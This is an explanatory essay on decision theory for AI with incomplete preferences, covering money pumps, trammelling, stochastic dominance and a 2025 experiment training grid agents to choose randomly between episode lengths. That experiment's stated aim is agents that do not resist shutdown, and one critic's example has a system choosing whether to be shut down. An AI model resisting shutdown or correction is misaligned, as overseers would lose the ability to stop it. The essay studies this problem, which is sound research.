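Suppose the robot holds A+ and knows that the dispatcher will offer B and then A. It can keep A+, stop at B or continue to A. Ending with A is worse than keeping A+, so the robot rules that plan out. If it swaps A+ for B, it then refuses A, even though A and B are unranked, because it could have kept A+. If it instead starts with A and expects offers of B and then A+, it rules out keeping A because it could end with A+. It accepts B and may then stop there or continue to A+.

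Petersen assumes only that the ranking contains no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. Any partial ranking in the sense used here qualifies. His theorems cover several ways of planning:

- A robot that knows what each choice leads to, and makes a new plan at every step, ends with an outcome that was not worse than any other available at the start. This also holds with chance events, provided that their probabilities don't depend on what the robot plans to do afterwards.
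- A robot that reasons backwards from its final choice gets the same guarantee without that condition on probabilities. Without the part of the rule about earlier plans, it may still take a dominated course.
- A robot that commits to its best initial plan and carries it out is safe by construction.

These results rebut the claim that incomplete rankings must lead to dominated choices. However, the robot's choice between B and A now depends on whether it once had A+, which some philosophers consider irrational. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that an engineer needs to know only whether a machine can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can. But the robot's software must record the routes it has given up. If a restart erases the record, the dispatcher can use the pump again.

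### Whether following the rule completes the ranking

A robot that always refuses A after giving up A+ for B behaves as if B were better than A. If enough of its choices follow this pattern, it may eventually act as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the robot knows the possible sequences of choices in advance. In his example, a mule can't compare hay with water, picks the hay arbitrarily and walks towards it. We can now predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water.

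Unexpected offers, however, can restrict the robot's choices. If it gives up A+ for B, thinking that the choice is final, and then learns that it can have A instead, it has to refuse. Petersen proves a limit on this restriction for options that form groups, where every pair within a group is ranked or equal and no pair is ranked across groups. The robot can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. This guarantee covers sequences of choices without chance events.

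Many rankings don't divide into such groups. A 20-minute route that crushes four plants is worse than both A and B, so it would have to belong to the same group as each of them, even though A and B are unranked against each other. Adding one bad route to the robot's map therefore breaks the assumption. The theorem better suits a system whose designers trained it never to compare options of different kinds.

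In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the completion to the start. Once the robot picks a plan, it acts as though it had a complete ranking that favours that plan, and he thinks this later behaviour is what matters for safety. Jeremy Gillen adds that designers who would accept any of several complete rankings could install one at random. In his view, Petersen's rule has the AI system make the same arbitrary choice just before it acts.

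Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since a robot that takes B tonight may take A+ tomorrow from the same list. If the robot's choices among A, A+ and B over many deliveries follow the pattern in the small-improvement test, no single complete ranking explains them, even one with ties. But Gillen is right that some complete ranking fits whatever the robot does in one delivery. The value of the incomplete ranking therefore depends on whether the designer needs the robot to remain willing to choose either way.

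The rule also gives the robot no reason to preserve its incomplete ranking. If it fixed w at 2 before setting out, the old ranking would still permit all its later choices. A designer who wants the ranking to stay incomplete would have to prevent such changes separately.

### Improving both prizes in a gamble

Planning ahead doesn't settle how the robot should compare gambles. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes a difficult case known as opaque sweetening. In the robot's version, B+ is a version of route B that takes 15 minutes. The designer doesn't rank A against B+, or A+ against B. Under each of two plans, a coin toss determines the robot's route.

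| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average minutes | Average plants crushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | 13 | 2 |
| Improved | B+ | A+ | 12 | 2 |

The improved plan seems clearly better, because it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. But if the coin lands heads, the designer doesn't prefer B+ to A, and if it lands tails, she doesn't prefer A+ to B. So she won't prefer the improved plan's result to the original plan's, however the coin lands.

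Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, compare two principles that give conflicting answers:

- Under Stochastic Dominance, a person must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of something at least as good and, for some outcome, a higher chance. The designer must therefore prefer the improved plan.
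- Under Statewise Maximality, she may decline to prefer a gamble if she may also decline to prefer its result in every state, here heads or tails. She is therefore free not to prefer the improved plan.

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that the designer may defer to her better-informed self. She knows that she won't prefer the improved plan once she sees the coin, so she needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in other cases. Suppose one plan gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. However the coin lands, the designer will prefer one plan's result to the other's, but before the toss she should be indifferent between the plans.

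Another argument is that gambles matter only as ways to get preferred outcomes, so states in which neither outcome is preferred should count as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Consider three gambles that depend on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

If unranked states are neutral, G1 is better than G2, because it gives a better result in state 1 and their results are unranked in the other two states. In the same way, G2 is better than G3 because of state 2, and G3 is better than G1 because of state 3. Yet all three gambles offer the same chances of the same results. This refutes the idea that unranked states are neutral, but not Statewise Maximality, which only permits a lack of preference.

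In their direct argument, Francis and Gustafsson compare the improved plan with a reversed version of the original, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The improved plan is better than the reversed one whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the designer doesn't care which side of a fair coin gives A and which gives B, the reversed plan is as good as the original, so the improved plan must be better than the original too.

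They derive this indifference by adding an outcome that is worse than both A and B, such as E, the 20-minute route that crushes four plants. A and E are easy to compare, so it shouldn't matter which side of a coin gives A and which gives E. The same goes for B and E. Now consider gambles over three equally likely states:

1. Start with A, B and E in states 1, 2 and 3.
2. Exchange A with E to get E, B, A.
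3. Exchange E with B to get B, E, A.
4. Exchange E with A to get B, A, E.

Each exchange leaves the gamble as good as it was before, so the first gamble is as good as the last. Both give E in state 3. If a state in which two gambles give the same result can't affect how they compare, then getting A in state 1 and B in state 2 is as good as getting B in state 1 and A in state 2.

A defender of Statewise Maximality would have to deny one of the premises, such as the transitivity of "at least as good as" or the rule about ignoring shared results. Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling when preferences are incomplete, but still find it more compelling than Statewise Maximality. A robot that requires a set of formulas to agree already follows Stochastic Dominance here, because the improved plan is a minute faster on average for every w.

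### Random choices that could be better

Gillen uses a similar shift of probability to criticise systems that choose at random between unranked options. Suppose the robot can always take route B, and can also take A+ when traffic is light, which is 90% of the time, or the slower A when traffic is heavy. The robot checks the traffic, then tosses a coin between B and whichever of A+ or A is available. It could instead take B whenever traffic is heavy and 44.4% of the time when traffic is light. It would then take B about as often overall but never take the slower A.

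| Plan | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin in either case | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Adjust the odds to the traffic | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The adjusted plan takes B just as often and replaces A with A+. It is better under Stochastic Dominance, although the robot has no reason to prefer B to A or A+ to B in any single state of the traffic. A robot that chooses one plan without tossing a coin, such as taking B whatever the traffic, avoids this loss. But some designers want the system to keep choosing at random.

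In Gillen's example, the system chooses whether to be shut down, and the better plan is to shut itself down after bad luck. One participant in the discussion replied that a system need not assign probabilities to its own future choices, and that Thornley had already acknowledged similar cases as a limitation of his proposal. The reply about probabilities is weak if the system can predict its own behaviour, since it then has the information to find the better plan.

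### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to choose at random between options they should not rank. They want an AI system to have no preference about how long it runs, so that it won't resist being switched off. It should still have preferences among courses of action that last equally long.

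The agents move around small grids, collecting coins before time runs out. In the main example, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one.

The researchers group episodes in the same grid into a series of 64. For a coin of value c collected in episode i, the reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

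N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length. The number λ, here 0.9, reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length. Dividing by m makes the best result in a short episode worth as much as the best result in a long one.

Suppose a series had only two episodes and the agent collected all it could in both. It would earn 1.95 if it chose the same length twice and 2.05 if it chose different lengths. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't deliberately alternate. The most it can earn on average is 2.00, by choosing each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one episode, the best policy is to choose all available lengths equally often and collect as much as possible in each.

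They measure two properties:

- Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 episodes each.

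| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.900 | 0.995 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means choosing one length about 97% of the time, and 0.995 means a split of about 54 to 46. The special reward therefore led agents to choose nearly evenly between lengths while making them slightly less useful, and they learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents.

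People may not know m exactly outside a simple grid, so Thornley and colleagues ran another test without it. They varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to roughly an 89-to-11 split, for every value from 0.1 to 10.

These agents stored their policies in tables, and the results of their actions were certain. The researchers planned to test neural networks, unfamiliar grids and chance events. The grid experiments didn't test whether an agent that is willing to choose a length at random would also refuse to give something up to change the odds. The researchers expect that it would, because it would be self-defeating to freely choose to toss a coin and then give something up to bias it.

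Their theoretical argument for it also assumes that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Bonatti and colleagues used a similar condition, and Francis and Gustafsson reject it. In their example, someone can take a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days' holiday, or accept an even chance of two others, one with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The certain job pays $10,000 more and gives 5 more days' holiday than the gamble does on average, so she may prefer it to the gamble even if she can't rank it against either of the other jobs.

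### Missing preferences and ties

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so that an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. By this definition, an agent that randomly picks one option 89% of the time and the other 11% lacks a preference. A learner that treats the less frequent choices as errors would infer a clear preference for the option chosen more often.

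Someone who picks at random between two options may consider them equal or leave them unranked, and the small-improvement test can help show which. For example, Thornley picks at random between pistachio ice cream and plain mint, and still does when the mint has chocolate chips, although he always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. If he considered pistachio and plain mint equal, he would always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

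The trained agents show the same pattern. In one grid, agents reliably preferred a coin worth 2 to a coin worth 1 in long episodes, but chose at random between a long episode with the coin worth 2 and a short episode with a coin worth 1. In another grid, agents chose at random between long and short episodes that each offered a coin worth 1. If a single agent made all these choices, they would show that it left the long and short episodes unranked rather than ranking them equally.

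The researchers trained a separate agent for each grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent trained on several grids would behave the same way, as they predict. The reward also divides the agent's total by the best total available for that episode length, so the larger coin in the first grid didn't make the long episode more rewarding. For the test without this division, the researchers recommend a smaller λ when the difference in value is larger, which suggests that a big enough improvement would make the agent choose the better option more often.

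The reward also ranks all policies, even though the trained agent's choices can leave some outcomes unranked. Over two episodes, the average reward is 2.00 for choosing at random and 1.95 for always choosing the same length. Training therefore gives the agent an incentive to randomise, which isn't the same as having no view about which option is better.

Thornley expects such agents' preferences to become complete once they leave the training environment. In the real world, almost every action leads to a gamble over trajectories of different lengths. He argues that, under further assumptions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length.
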